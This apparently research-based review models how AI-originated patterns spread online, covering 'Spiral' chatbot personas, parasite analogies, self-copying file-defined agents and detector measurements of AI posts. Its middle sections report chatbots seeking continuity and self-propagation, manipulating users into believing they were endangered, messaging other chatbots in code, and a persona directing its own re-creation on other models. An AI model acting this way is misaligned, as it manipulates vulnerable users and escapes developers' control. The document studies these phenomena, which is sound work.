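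In Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), Ugander said that restraining the largest accounts, or warning users about stories that have come through long chains, would slow true and false news equally. Ugander preferred to make false news less infectious, for instance by asking people to consider whether a story is accurate before they share it. This is an objection to using the shape of a story's spread as a test for harm. Restraining large accounts could still shrink a harmful AI-originated pattern, but it would shrink harmless ones too.

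Outside researchers often can't see the shape of a cascade. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) notes that X, Bluesky, Mastodon and Threads credit every reshare to the original poster, which makes a long chain look like a star. Researchers have to guess the missing links, and the room for error grows with the cascade. When a repost named no source, Goel and colleagues assumed it came from the followed account that had posted the item most recently. This guess was right 79 percent of the time on a test set with known sources.

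### Simple and complex contagion

In the branching model, p stays the same no matter how many adopters a person has already met. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, call this a simple contagion, because contact with one source can be enough. Repeated messages from that source add up. If each exposure has a 4 percent chance of success, 20 exposures have a combined chance of 1 − 0.96²⁰, or 56 percent. In a strict complex contagion, a person adopts only after contact with two or more sources, so 20 messages from the same friend are not enough.

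Centola and Macy give several reasons why people might wait for more sources before adopting a behavior. Some actions are worthwhile only if others join in. A strange story is more credible when several people tell it, and a strange behavior is less embarrassing when friends already do it. Excitement can also build up in a group. By this reasoning, picking up "delve" is probably a simple contagion, since people risk nothing by using the word. Announcing that one's chatbot has awakened invites ridicule, so it is a better candidate for a complex contagion, though nobody has measured how many sources people need.

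Hashtags show that the difference can exist online. In *Differences in the Mechanics of Information Diffusion Across Topics*, Romero, Meeder and Kleinberg studied the 500 hashtags used by the most people in Twitter messages collected in 2009 and early 2010. They calculated how likely a user was to adopt a hashtag right after the first, second or later contact had used it. On average, the chance peaked at two to four contacts. It then fell quickly for conversational phrases such as #dontyouhate, while for political hashtags further contacts kept having an unusually large effect. The researchers took this as support for complex contagion, but it may partly reflect like-minded people talking to each other, since users chose their own contacts.

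Members of a small private server may see a pattern from several people when users of a large feed would not. Suppose people adopt a pattern only after seeing it from two others, and five people have already adopted it. On a 20-member server where everyone reads everything, the other 15 members see it from all five. On a platform with 10,000 users, where each person reads posts by 20 others chosen at random, the chance of seeing it from at least two of the five is about 1 in 26,000. The pattern would probably stall on the large platform but could spread to everyone on the server.

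Patterns spread less easily out of a Discord server than within it. Centola and Macy argue that a complex contagion needs a wide bridge between groups, meaning several ties that lead to the same place. Five members of a server who all join one subreddit build a wide bridge and could give its readers the several sources they need, while a Spiral user who posts in ten subreddits builds ten narrow bridges. Centola later tested the value of such clustering in experiments on people.

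Later models weaken the case for small, tight groups. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, gave simulated people a low probability of adopting a pattern after meeting a few adopters and a higher one after meeting more. They compared clustered networks, in which a person's contacts know each other, with networks of random ties. Clustered ties reinforce a pattern, but more of their exposures reach people who have already adopted it. Even under the most favorable conditions, clustered networks did better by a margin of 5 percent in only 22 percent of the combinations of the two probabilities. Clustering helped mainly when people almost never adopted after meeting too few adopters and nearly always adopted after meeting enough. Its advantage also shrank when adopters stayed influential for longer, as they might if a platform keeps old posts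 in view.

*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion. In simulations on real networks of households in rural China, adding 10 percent more ties at random sped up a complex contagion more than adding 25 percent more ties between people with a shared contact. Distant ties help the contagion spread if even a few people adopt by chance after contact with a single adopter. The prediction is therefore that a closed server can keep a demanding pattern alive among its members, but open links will usually carry it further.

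A group can also be too small to sustain a pattern. St-Onge, Iacopini and colleagues (2021), in *Influential groups for seeding and sustaining nonlinear contagion in heterogeneous hypergraphs*, modeled groups in which the pressure on each remaining member grows as a power of the number of adopters. If the power is 2, four adopters exert 16 times the pressure of one. People in the model can also drop a pattern, and under some conditions it survives only in the largest groups. When reinforcement is strong enough, starting with several adopters in one group works better than starting with well-connected individuals. The subreddits Lopez described, with about ten subscribers and one regular poster, would offer little reinforcement. A server with a hundred active members would offer more if they read each other's messages.

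For some settings of the model, strong reinforcement can also cause a pattern to persist if it starts with many adopters but die out if it starts with few, all else being equal. R measured from lone adopters would then underestimate what an organized group could sustain. Moderators would also find it easier to stop such a pattern early than to remove it once it was common.

### How visible votes turn early luck into a lasting lead

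Cumulative advantage is the tendency of popular things to gain popularity faster. An urn model, named for the urn of colored balls mathematicians use to describe it, shows how this works. Two equally good posts, A and B, start with one vote each. The site shows each new reader one post, chosen with a probability equal to its share of the votes so far, and the reader upvotes it. The first reader is equally likely to see either post. If that reader sees A, then A has two of the three votes, and the next reader sees it with a probability of two thirds.

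Each post's share of the votes eventually settles, and every final share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. In half of all runs, one post ends up with more than three quarters of the votes. The post that wins the first vote finishes ahead 75 percent of the time. If the site ignored votes and showed both posts equally often, each would end up close to 50 percent. Matthew Salganik's experiments with music downloads tested this effect on real listeners.

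Many sites rank posts, so a post's exposure depends on its position, not its exact share of votes. Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic (2019) proved in *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes* that under broad conditions such a ranking eventually stops changing. In one of their examples, a post's chance of getting the next vote depends on its own appeal plus a bonus for its rank. Suppose post A has an appeal of 3, post B has an appeal of 2, and the top post gets a bonus of 5. If B leads, it receives 7/10 of new votes and may stay on top forever. With a bonus of only 0.5, B would receive 2.5/5.5 of new votes, or 45 percent, while leading, so A would overtake it. A platform that gives the top position a smaller advantage makes a post's appeal matter more, but an appealing post can still be harmful.

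Luck also matters less when readers can compare posts. *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (2022) models a site that picks a few items according to their popularity rank and a reader who chooses the best of them. The best item is passed over only when the site doesn't show it, so a feed that sometimes shows unpopular items gives a good item more chances to recover from a bad start.

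### Where AI content breaks the assumptions

These models treat every account as a separate person. One operator can run 50 agents, so a single decision can produce 50 apparent adopters. The same operator can supply all the sources that a complex contagion requires, as long as readers believe the accounts are independent. Early votes are even easier to fake. If an operator adds four votes to post A at the start of the urn example, A finishes ahead 97 percent of the time. Honest agents can also distort votes. Moltbook's instruction file advised all agents to upvote generously.

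Diffusion models can be wrong in a different way when the same behavior appears independently in many places. Centola and Macy say that fads and urban legends do not usually become widespread because many people invent them independently. Goel and colleagues assumed in their simulations that separate introductions of the same item would rarely run into each other. Both assumptions are reasonable for people, but not for chatbots that run on the same model.

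If 1,000 chatbots produce a persona independently and each case leads to an average of 0.2 more through copying, the total is 1,000/(1 − 0.2), or 1,250. A platform that stopped all copying would still have 1,000 cases. An observer who traced all 1,250 back to one original would calculate an R of 0.9992 and expect that stopping copying would prevent almost all of them. Guessing who copied whom from the order of posts makes this mistake more likely, because two users who follow each other will look like source and copy even if their chatbots produced the persona separately. Users who check one chatbot's claim with another may also mistake agreement for independent confirmation when both models learned from similar data.

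Paraphrase, by contrast, lowers the estimate. Goel and colleagues could follow a web link because it stays the same in every post, but a person can have a model reword a manifesto in seconds. If tracking software recognizes only half of the copies, a true R of 0.8 looks like 0.4, and each missed copy looks like a new original. Since independent appearance raises the estimate, a measured R for an AI-originated pattern could be too high or too low. Researchers who measure infection rates among agents in a laboratory can avoid much of this error by controlling what each agent reads.

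A reworded version can also spread widely without being any more infectious than the original. Juul studied how many later cases descend from a randomly chosen case in a simulated epidemic. The probability of having d descendants falls only as 1/d², so slowly that the average keeps growing with the size of the population. Data on altered memes on Facebook showed a similar pattern. Most paraphrases would lead to few copies or none, but one that appears early could be the source of a large share of the copies. A filter that matched the original wording would miss every copy that kept the new wording.

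## Evolutionary models of which AI personas spread

Diffusion models calculate how far a given pattern will spread, but not which version of it will last once people and chatbots reword it. If users share some versions more often than others, and each copy resembles its source, the versions they share more become more common with every round of copying. Biologists call this selection. Several writers on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, have used it to explain why certain chatbot personas spread, though they argue mostly by analogy and have little data.

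### Selection through training data

Raymond Douglas's *Selection Pressures on LM Personas* (2025) set out an early version of the argument a few days before the number of Spiral cases jumped. A language model can play many characters, and which one it plays depends on the training text, how easily the model produces each character, and what the user seems to expect. Users then post the most striking conversations. Readers come to expect the same character, and developers may train later models on the posts, so the character becomes more likely to appear again.

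Douglas's example is Nova, a name that chatbots often gave themselves when they told users they wanted to survive and to spread word of their existence. Douglas imagines an opposite character, Stella, which also believes it is conscious but denies it and asks the user to delete the chat. Stella might be as common as Nova in private, but hardly anyone would post about it, so later models would learn little about it. This feedback loop therefore favors outspoken characters, and a platform strengthens the effect if its ranking shows strange screenshots to many people.

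Douglas reports that Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also appeared in Meta's Llama models, and that one Llama model spontaneously took on the persona of Jabberwacky, a chatbot from the 1990s. These examples suggest that a character can persist through training text, but they don't show that outspoken characters displace quiet ones, because nobody can count the quiet ones.

Douglas credits the researcher Jan Kulveit with prompting the post. *The Pando Problem* (Kulveit, 2025) argues that it is often unclear what counts as one AI individual. The title refers to a grove in Utah where about 47,000 aspen trunks grow from a single root system. One model can likewise support several characters. Kulveit thinks that someone with enough text from a character could probably re-create it by training a different model, so a persona could outlast the model where it first appeared.

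### The parasite theory

In *Persona Parasitology* (February 2026), Douglas tried to work out what Lopez's comparison of Spiral personas to parasites predicts. Parasites have evolved dozens of times. They need hosts with resources, a way to capture those resources, and a way to reproduce and reach new hosts. Douglas argues that chatbots meet these conditions because users have time and attention, persuasive text can redirect both, and there are several routes to new users.

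In Douglas's account, what reproduces is a pattern of information that can persist in either the user or the model. Douglas treats this pattern as a parasite, the user and the model as its hosts, and the persona as a symptom. Like a virus, the pattern can't move or act by itself.

If Douglas is right, a persona's manner reveals little about the harm done by the pattern behind it. A persona may plead sincerely for peaceful coexistence while the pattern takes over the user's life. Personas that express distress about the end of a chat may be common simply because users save and share them more often. Douglas thinks a persona's good intentions are no reason to drop caution, but doesn't think people are entitled to ignore what personas say.

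### How each route limits harm

A parasite can often make more copies of itself by taking more from its host, but if it disables the host too early, it loses the chance to spread. Biologists call the harm to the host virulence. How virulent a parasite can be and still spread depends on how it travels, and Douglas applies this to the four transmission routes. Douglas says little about particular platform features in the essay, so the last column of the table extends the argument.

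| Route | Biological counterpart | Harm to the user that the route tolerates | Platform features that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private conversation | Close contact | Low, because the user has to keep coming back | Private spaces, and the chatbot's own memory |
| Public posting | An animal that carries a parasite to new hosts | Higher, because the user only has to stay well enough to post | Ranking, cross-posting and moderation |
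| Training data | Contaminated soil or water | Higher still, because the text remains after the user stops | How long posts stay public, and who may collect them |
| Agent to agent | Close contact between AI systems | No limit, because no person carries the pattern | Threading and instruction files |

A platform's ranking could change which persona spreads better. Suppose, as an invented example, that each public post produces an average of 0.02 new adopters. Users of a mild persona post once a week for 50 weeks, so R, the average number of new adopters per user, is 1 × 50 × 0.02, or 1. Users of a severe persona post five times a week but break down after six weeks, so R is 5 × 6 × 0.02, or 0.6, and the mild persona spreads better. If the ranking doubles the audience for dramatic posts, the severe persona's R rises to 1.2 and it spreads better than the mild one. Douglas notes that a user's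 breakdown might itself attract attention, which has no close parallel in most diseases.

Douglas concludes that personas that get people to post a lot should end up much more harmful than those in lasting private relationships, but no one has compared the two groups. Private conversations can do severe harm. One user whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die. A fair comparison would have to include users who had reported no harm, and allow for the possibility that people in a crisis post more, whatever persona they use.

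### Four predictions and the evidence so far

Douglas expected distinct strains to appear within about a year, each suited to one route of spread. Some would sustain long relationships, while others would burn out quickly. Some would suit Reddit, others Discord, and some would attract people with no interest in mysticism. If the personas still looked alike by late 2026, when Douglas planned to check, selection was probably weak. The parasite theory would not be much use if single personas often used several routes.

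By early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a check. It would require a collection of personas from several platforms, each recorded with its date and sorted by route and by harm. The closest research measures what users talk about. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit communities for AI companions, describes an analysis by Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi of more than 3,300 posts about romantic AI companions, written between 2017 and 2025. Over time, the posts dealt less with intimate experiences and more with technology, governance and consequences, but this doesn't show that the personas changed.

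Informal reports suggest decline rather than new strains. In a comment under Douglas's essay, a moderator of r/ControlProblem, a subreddit about AI risk, guessed that submissions of this kind had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier number, but had not counted them. In December 2025, before OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o, Lopez found that half of the accounts she tracked had gone quiet. Her original cases also fit poorly with specialization, since the typical persona began in private conversation, moved to public posting and sometimes exchanged coded messages with other chatbots. Douglas could answer that the strains had not yet had time to separate.

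Selection takes time. If one version of a seed produces 10 percent more copies per generation than another, and a generation lasts two weeks, its numbers relative to the other grow about twelvefold in a year. If a generation lasts a year because the pattern has to pass through the training of a new model, the gain is only 10 percent. With few users, chance could outweigh either effect.

Douglas also expected personas to keep the behaviors that help them spread, such as seeking continuity, campaigning for AI rights and sharing seeds, while spirals and alchemical symbols drifted or disappeared. Douglas acknowledged, however, that spirals may be useful because of their association with recursion and growth. The mystical style may also last because models produce it anew each time, as they seemed to in the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues. Moderation could affect which symbols survive,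 since a familiar symbol that helps believers find each other also helps moderators find their posts.

Douglas also predicted that if developers or platforms suppressed the personas, versions that evade the countermeasures would appear within months. According to *Persona self-replication experiment*, an April 2026 post on LessWrong, OpenAI did suppress them by training its models not to support "awakened" personas, redirecting suspicious conversations to a different model, and finally removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The old prompts still circulate, but pasting one into another model doesn't reliably bring back the same persona. LessWrong commenters noticed people with AI partners moving from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude, though one commenter had not seen the people who wrote the strangest posts do so.

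The wave therefore seems to have ended without much evasion, but this is weak evidence against the prediction, because outsiders would not notice a persona that evaded detection well. The post also argues that suppression worked only because OpenAI controlled the model completely and chose to train against the personas, and because other developers gave them no refuge. In the post's laboratory experiment, an awakened persona with technical help directed its own re-creation on other models with reasonable fidelity.

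Finally, Douglas expected harm to split into very mild cases and severe ones, with fewer in between, but was particularly unsure of this. The available data would probably be skewed toward severe cases even if the prediction were false, because people with a mild attachment to a persona have little reason to report it. Testing the prediction is therefore not possible with a collection of public posts, but could be done with a random sample of chatbot users.

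### Agents defined by text files

Spiral personas needed people to carry text from one chat to another. *Personality Self-Replicators*, by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax (2026), considers agents that might spread without this help. OpenClaw is a free program for running agents, and a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. A copy can download the program and use a model on a company's servers, so only these small files have to move. The parameters of a large model might take up a terabyte, 20 million times as much.

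Such agents would fit evolutionary theory better than Spiral personas do, because a file can pass on a personality exactly, while a seed only produces a similar one. Agents also add to their own files as they work, and copies would inherit these additions. If some versions lasted longer or made more copies, selection would occur. On a social network for agents, ranking could influence selection by determining whose advice other agents see and save.

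The post describes a future risk. Copies would need computers, money and access to a model, and the companies that provide these could cut them off. eggsyntax expects harm like that of computer viruses, much less than an escaped advanced model could cause. In the comments, eggsyntax put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20 percent, excluding scams started by people, partly because freely available models were still poor at long tasks, so a few companies controlled access to the capable ones. Another commenter put the chance that self-copying agents would appear by the end of the year at 50 percent.

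That commenter also warned against countermeasures that remove most copies but not all. As with bacteria that survive antibiotics, the remaining copies would be the ones that resist removal, and they would have less competition. The same could happen on a platform whose moderators delete only the most recognizable seeds.

### Users' beliefs

A commenter under *The Rise of Parasitic AI* objected that the parasite comparison ignores why people post these texts. Many of them seem to believe that a sentient being is in trouble and that posting will help it, which would make their motive misguided altruism. The commenter compared Lopez's approach to an account of Christianity that describes people gathering in large buildings to read a strange text aloud but never mentions what they believe.

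Another commenter thought the omission was a strength. Versions in which a chatbot claims to be sentient will spread whether or not the claim is true, so an analyst can study their spread without deciding whether it is. The objector agreed that the truth of the claim might not matter but insisted that people's belief in it did. Without an account of why someone shares one text and ignores hundreds of others, the theory can't predict which texts will spread.

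Lopez replied that a host's motives don't determine whether it has a parasite. An ant infected with a fungus that controls its behavior might feel happy and want to share the feeling. She also thought that chatbots had given many users an inflated sense of their own importance, though others in the discussion suspected that these users had felt that way before they used chatbots.

The objector has the stronger argument about prediction. Belief in AI sentience recurs in the case summaries by Moore and colleagues. One user showed the chatbot articles and accounts from acquaintances that contradicted its claims. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and convinced the user that they were in danger for having discovered a suppressed truth. In the branching model, beliefs like these help determine the adoption probability p. A selection model can compare versions once it has a value of p for each,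 but it can't supply those values.

The dispute also matters in practice because, if people post out of fear for a suffering being, deleting their posts may confirm the fear, and explaining how seeds work might discourage more of them from posting than deletion would. No one seems to have tested this on users of Spiral personas.

### Recombination and deliberate design

A biological strain stays distinct because its genes pass down in a fairly orderly way, but a user can merge two manifestos in a minute or ask a chatbot to do it. Douglas admits that such mixing could make lineages incoherent, though it might also speed up adaptation. Douglas guesses that mixing will stay limited because successful personas seem to need a strong sense of identity, and because specialists may still do better than blends. By contrast, eggsyntax expects file-defined agents to split and combine freely.

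Biological mutation is undirected, but a chatbot or its user can deliberately write what they think will persuade people. A commenter under *Persona Parasitology* argued that this undermines many of its predictions, since a persona could improve without repeated rounds of selection. A reply compared the process to human culture, in which people developed good ways of preparing food by keeping what worked, without knowing why it worked. On this view, an AI's reasoning would explore only a small part of what is possible, and much of the remaining improvement would come from selection. The reply added that selection matters most when people screen for bad intentions, because patterns that spread well without any such intention would pass the screening.

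The two processes call for different responses from a platform. If a few skilled authors design the successful seeds, moderators can concentrate on those authors. If many people make small changes and the feed promotes whatever gets a reaction, new authors will replace those who leave, and the ranking rule matters more.

### Whether the patterns evolve at all

Some critics reject the evolutionary account. One commenter on Douglas's essay argued that developers make models by training them, and that copies of a model's parameters contain no errors, so natural selection has no mutations to work on. On this view, parasitic behavior would be a by-product of training, or a tactic that a capable AI uses only while it serves some goal, and predicting the next persona would mean studying the developer's aims.

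This is a good argument about parameters, but in Douglas's theory the thing that reproduces is text, which people and models do alter as they pass it on. In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues let language models communicate only with themselves or each other. They observed that self-replicating prompts, texts that lead any model that receives them to write something similar, naturally tended to evolve. Text can therefore replicate while a model's parameters stay fixed. The experiments had no human users, so they can't show that the same thing happened on Reddit.

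Another commenter explained the Spiral wave more simply, arguing that some users love vaguely spiritual talk, so training that rewards approval or engagement will teach a model to produce it. The spores and the conversations between chatbots would then have contributed little to the wave. As evidence, the commenter said that new cases had stopped appearing in large numbers once GPT-4o was gone. This explanation also fits the sudden rise in April 2025, which Lopez attributes to a model update, and her later view that the personas usually appeared spontaneously.

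In the branching model, if personas keep appearing independently and each case leads to an average of R more through copying, then copying accounts for a share R of all cases, and copies of copies for a share R². With an R of 0.2, 20 percent of cases come from copying and only 4 percent are copies of copies. Selection needs many rounds of copying to change a pattern, so it would have had little effect. With an R of 0.9, 81 percent of cases would be copies of copies, and small differences between seeds could add up. Nobody has measured R for Spiral personas, but the signs of independent appearance suggest that it was low, and that changes to the AI model did more than competition between seeds to determine which personas people met in 2025.

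## Measurements of AI-generated content on human social media

Between July and October 2026, one commercial detector flagged 18 percent of the posts its users saw on five large platforms as AI-generated. On LinkedIn it flagged 42 percent. These figures show where people most often come across AI text, and so where they have the most opportunity to copy it. They don't measure the spread of AI-originated patterns, since a manager who has a chatbot write a post about a promotion adds to the total without copying anything from another user.

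### Shares by platform

The largest counts come from Pangram and GPTZero, two companies that sell AI detectors. Each offers a browser extension that checks posts as users scroll, so the counts cover what users see rather than everything posted. Spero (2026), in *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*, analyzed 1,002,627 items of more than 50 words that Pangram's users chose to share with the company. Cui (2026), in *Scrolling through ghosts*, used 43 million posts that GPTZero's users scanned between February and October.

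| Platform | Pangram, spring 2026 | GPTZero, July to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | about 26% | 42% |
| Facebook | not covered | 25% |
| X | 10.0% | 13% |
| Reddit | 4.4% | about 5% |
| YouTube | not covered | about 5% |
| All platforms covered | 13.8% | 18% |

Pangram's 26 percent figure for LinkedIn is calculated from Spero's other numbers. LinkedIn accounted for a third of the scanned items and 62 percent of the flagged ones. Pangram's more widely quoted figure of over 40 percent applies only to LinkedIn posts longer than 250 words. On most platforms, the share of posts flagged varies with length. GPTZero flagged 38 percent of posts between 1,000 and 2,000 characters, about twice its overall rate.

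The growth of this share is harder to measure. Hutchinson (2026), in *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated*, reports that GPTZero's overall figure rose from 10 percent early in the year to 19 percent in July. But the early figure covered three platforms and the later one covered five, including Facebook, where the share is high. The trend on LinkedIn alone is better evidence. GPTZero's figure there rose from about 30 percent in March to 42 percent in July, according to Bloomberg's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026), though the people using the extension may also have changed.

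*More than four in five LinkedIn posts now likely AI-generated* (AdNews, 2026) reports a much higher figure from another detector company, Originality.ai, which classed 81.2 percent of 5,000 public LinkedIn posts from July as likely AI. The posts had at least 100 words and covered nine chosen topics, and Originality.ai sampled them from what people published rather than from what appeared in feeds. The gap could come from the sampling, the detectors or LinkedIn's ranking, and the published figures aren't enough to separate these causes.

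### Errors in sampling and detection

People who install an AI detector are not typical users. Spero told 404 Media (*LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*) that Pangram's figures are probably a lower bound, because these people are more likely to mute accounts that post AI text. The figures could also be too high if people install a detector because their feeds are already full of AI text. The extensions work in a desktop browser, so they miss what people read in phone apps.

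Pangram says its detector wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000, which would mean about 100 mistakes in a million human-written posts. GPTZero reports no false positives among 10,402 student essays, but school essays are very different from Reddit comments. Neither figure measures how much AI text the detectors miss.

A Pew Research Center study offers a rough check on Pangram's claimed error rate. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran Open Pangram, a freely available model from the same company, on 490,000 English-language web pages. It flagged about 1 percent of .com pages collected in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Most of those flags were probably errors, so this model's error rate on ordinary web pages may be about a hundred times what Pangram claims for its commercial one. A 1 percent error rate would barely affect the LinkedIn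 figures, but it could account for about half of the 1.9 percent of Reddit replies that Pangram didn't class as human.

In July 2026, Open Pangram flagged as AI-generated 10 percent of the pages in Pew Research Center's sample and over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. These figures describe the open web, not social media, because the sample probably contains too few pages that require a login.

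Academic estimates for Reddit are older and also low. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) checked about nine million long comments posted in 51 popular subreddits from 2022 to 2024. They counted a comment as AI-generated only if their detector gave it a probability of at least 99 percent. The highest monthly share in any subreddit was 8.5 percent, in r/teenagers in February 2023, and most subreddits stayed far below that. Lowering the threshold to 95 percent doubled the estimated prevalence. About 2 percent of active users wrote all the flagged comments.

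*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) used a different detector and found the same contrast between platforms. La Cava and colleagues cite its estimates as roughly 40 percent for Medium and Quora but 2.5 percent for Reddit, where the detector's false positive rate was 1.7 percent. The exact levels are therefore uncertain, but every detector so far has found little AI text on Reddit, and all three that covered LinkedIn in 2026 found a lot there.

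### Tools, threads and local norms

LinkedIn's design is one possible reason for its high share of AI-generated posts. For years it offered a "Write with AI" button in the box where users compose posts, which made AI text nearly effortless to publish. But LinkedIn also differs from Reddit in subject matter and post length, and its users write under their own names for an audience of employers. LinkedIn moved to discourage AI posts in May, but the share GPTZero measured still rose between March and July. The button may still have mattered, because users who had grown used to it could turn to a separate chatbot.

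Subreddits run on the same software, so differences between them can't come from Reddit's basic design. La Cava and colleagues found that AI comments never exceeded 1.3 percent of the monthly total in r/politics but reached 6.3 percent in r/askscience. They suggest that people arguing about politics want to express their own views, while a science question lends itself to a ready-made answer. Moderators' rules also differ between subreddits, and the study doesn't separate their effect from the topic's.

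Spero found that 11.6 percent of top-level Reddit posts were AI-generated, while 98.1 percent of replies were human. Among items of similar length, a top-level post was still 5.25 times as likely as a reply to be AI-generated. On LinkedIn, however, comments were slightly more likely than posts to be AI-generated once Pangram took length into account. Both sites place replies under posts, so threading alone can't explain why AI text was less common in Reddit's replies than in its posts.

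Spero thinks Reddit's spam controls catch accounts that post many automated replies but miss top-level posts, which are fewer and reach more people. If so, a reader who only skims titles and opening posts would see AI text far more often than Reddit's 4.4 percent average implies.

### Fresh-account audits

A detector extension records feeds that people have shaped over years by following and muting accounts. A fresh-account audit is meant to remove that influence. The auditor opens a new account, scrolls through a fixed number of posts and categorizes each one. The result shows what the platform recommends when it has almost no data about the user.

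In *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, published in June 2026, the video-editing company Kapwing classified 294 of the first 500 TikTok videos, or 59 percent, as "AI slop," including the first one. In an earlier test on YouTube Shorts, it had counted 104 of 500, or 21 percent. According to Net Influencer, Kapwing's definition covered videos with obviously AI-generated visuals, as well as low-quality clips and compilations with clearly AI-generated scripts and voiceovers.

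The 500 TikTok videos were not independent draws, so the usual margin of error, about four percentage points around 59 percent, does not apply. TikTok adjusts its feed to the way a user scrolls, so lingering on a few AI videos early on could have brought more of them. Kapwing used one new account on each platform, and TikTok's feed also depends on language and location, so an account in another country might have seen very different videos. The tests took place at different times, which matters because the supply of AI video is changing quickly. The definition also mixes origin with quality, so it would exclude a polished AI video that fooled the reviewers but include a dull compilation with a synthetic voice.

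To support a firm comparison between platforms, auditors would open dozens of accounts in several countries on the same day, have each account watch every video for the same length of time, and have two people code the videos without knowing which platform they came from. Academic researchers are so far taking a different approach. Rutgers' *Social AI Feed Detector* is a browser extension that collects posts from volunteers' X and LinkedIn feeds for a university study. These posts will show what established users see, which is closer to the detector companies' question than to Kapwing's.

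### Reach compared with human posts

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison of reach, using misleading posts on X. It covers 82,076 posts to which users had attached a Community Note, a correction that appears once raters with differing views find it helpful. Based on the notes, a language model classified 6,024 of the posts, or 7.3 percent, as containing AI-generated material. Human coders who checked a sample largely agreed with its classifications.

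On average, the AI-generated posts had 40 percent more impressions (the number of times X displayed them), 17 percent more reposts and 48 percent more likes. They contained more pictures and videos and were nearly twice as likely to be about entertainment, though they came from accounts with fewer followers. When the researchers adjusted for such differences, the advantage shrank to 12 percent for impressions, 16 percent for reposts and 19 percent for likes.

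The AI-generated posts got about 17 percent fewer reposts per impression than the others when calculated from the unadjusted averages, and about the same number when calculated from the adjusted figures. This suggests that the AI-generated falsehoods owed their wider reach to greater exposure (k in the branching model) rather than a higher chance of being passed on (p). The comparison is rough because every repost also creates new impressions.

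The sample also limits the comparison because it includes only posts that users noticed, judged misleading and wrote a helpful note about. If note writers correct AI-generated pictures only once the pictures are very popular, but correct political claims even from small accounts, the AI posts will look more viral than they are. Drolsbach and colleagues counted reposts but did not reconstruct who reposted from whom, so their data can't show whether AI-generated posts spread through long chains or a few big broadcasts.

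AI comments had a similar modest advantage in Reddit votes. La Cava and colleagues compared the scores of AI and human comments in 102 combinations of subreddit and month. AI comments scored higher in 25 and lower in one (r/worldnews in June 2023), and there was no consistent difference in the other 76. Ten of the 25 came from a relationship advice forum, where an AI comment would outscore a randomly chosen human comment about 64% of the time, excluding ties.

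Those comparisons matched comments only by subreddit and month, not by length, topic or the author's popularity, and the AI comments were longer. Another seven of the 25 cases came from r/teenagers, starting in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. The researchers looked at some of the early flagged comments there and found repetitive text with little punctuation, which they attribute to older text generators. Teenagers repeatedly pasting the same joke could produce similar text, so some of the apparent preference for AI comments may be a preference for jokes posted by people.

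In *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (2024), Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein studied 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. Facebook's feed sometimes recommended the images to people who did not follow the pages and did not realize the images were artificial. A page with few followers could therefore reach a large audience, and a limit on resharing would have done little to stop it. Because the study only included pages chosen for posting AI images, with no matched group of pages posting ordinary photographs, it can't show that Facebook recommended AI images more often than similar real ones.

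### Chatbot words in writing and speech

Reposts and votes show that people pass AI content on, but not that they adopt its habits. Vocabulary is the best-measured case of imitation. Bestvater and colleagues found that among web pages published since ChatGPT's release, a set of words typical of AI, including "delve," "tapestry" and "testament," more than doubled in frequency between early 2023 and 2026. The construction "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled.

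Pasted AI text could account for all of the increase in vocabulary, from about 12 uses per 10,000 in early 2023 to 26 in early 2026. If AI wrote a third of the newer pages and people wrote the rest exactly as before, the overall rate would reach 26 if AI pages used these words 54 times per 10,000, four and a half times the human rate. The timing also suggests a connection with changes in the models. Most of the rise in vocabulary was over by early 2024, whereas nearly all of the rise in em dashes came after the end of 2024. If people were mainly copying a general "AI style" from each other, its parts would be less likely to spread at such different times.

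Studying speech largely avoids the problem of pasted text, and the podcast study by Yakura and colleagues also accounted for each word's trend before ChatGPT's release. Their method can't rule out a separate cause that arose after the release and affected only some words. For instance, news stories about "delve" as a sign of AI writing might have led people to say it more often, at least as a joke.

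Use of "delve" in science and technology podcasts later fell below its expected level. Speakers may have begun to avoid a word that made them sound like a chatbot, newer models may have used it less, or the word may have gone out of fashion. Only the randomized picture game fully rules out ordinary language change, and it measured imitation shortly after a single session.

None of these studies recorded what the speakers had read on social media, so they can't show how much platforms contributed. People who have learned to write like a chatbot are also more likely to set off AI detectors, which makes counts of AI posts less reliable.

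### Why high reach does not show that ranking favors AI

AI videos could fill a new account's feed because the ranking gives them an advantage or simply because there are so many of them. If 59 percent of the videos that TikTok considers suitable for new users are AI-generated, a system that ranks videos without regard to origin will show about 59 percent. Kapwing's audit would be evidence of a ranking advantage only if the AI-generated share of the available videos were clearly below 59 percent.

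Posting more videos also raises a creator's chance of having a hit. Suppose every video has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a hit, whether a person or an AI made it. Someone who films two videos a week has about a 10 percent chance of a hit in a year, while someone who generates 20 a day with AI is almost certain to have one. People who look only at the hits will see many AI videos, even though each one was no more likely to succeed than a video made by a person.

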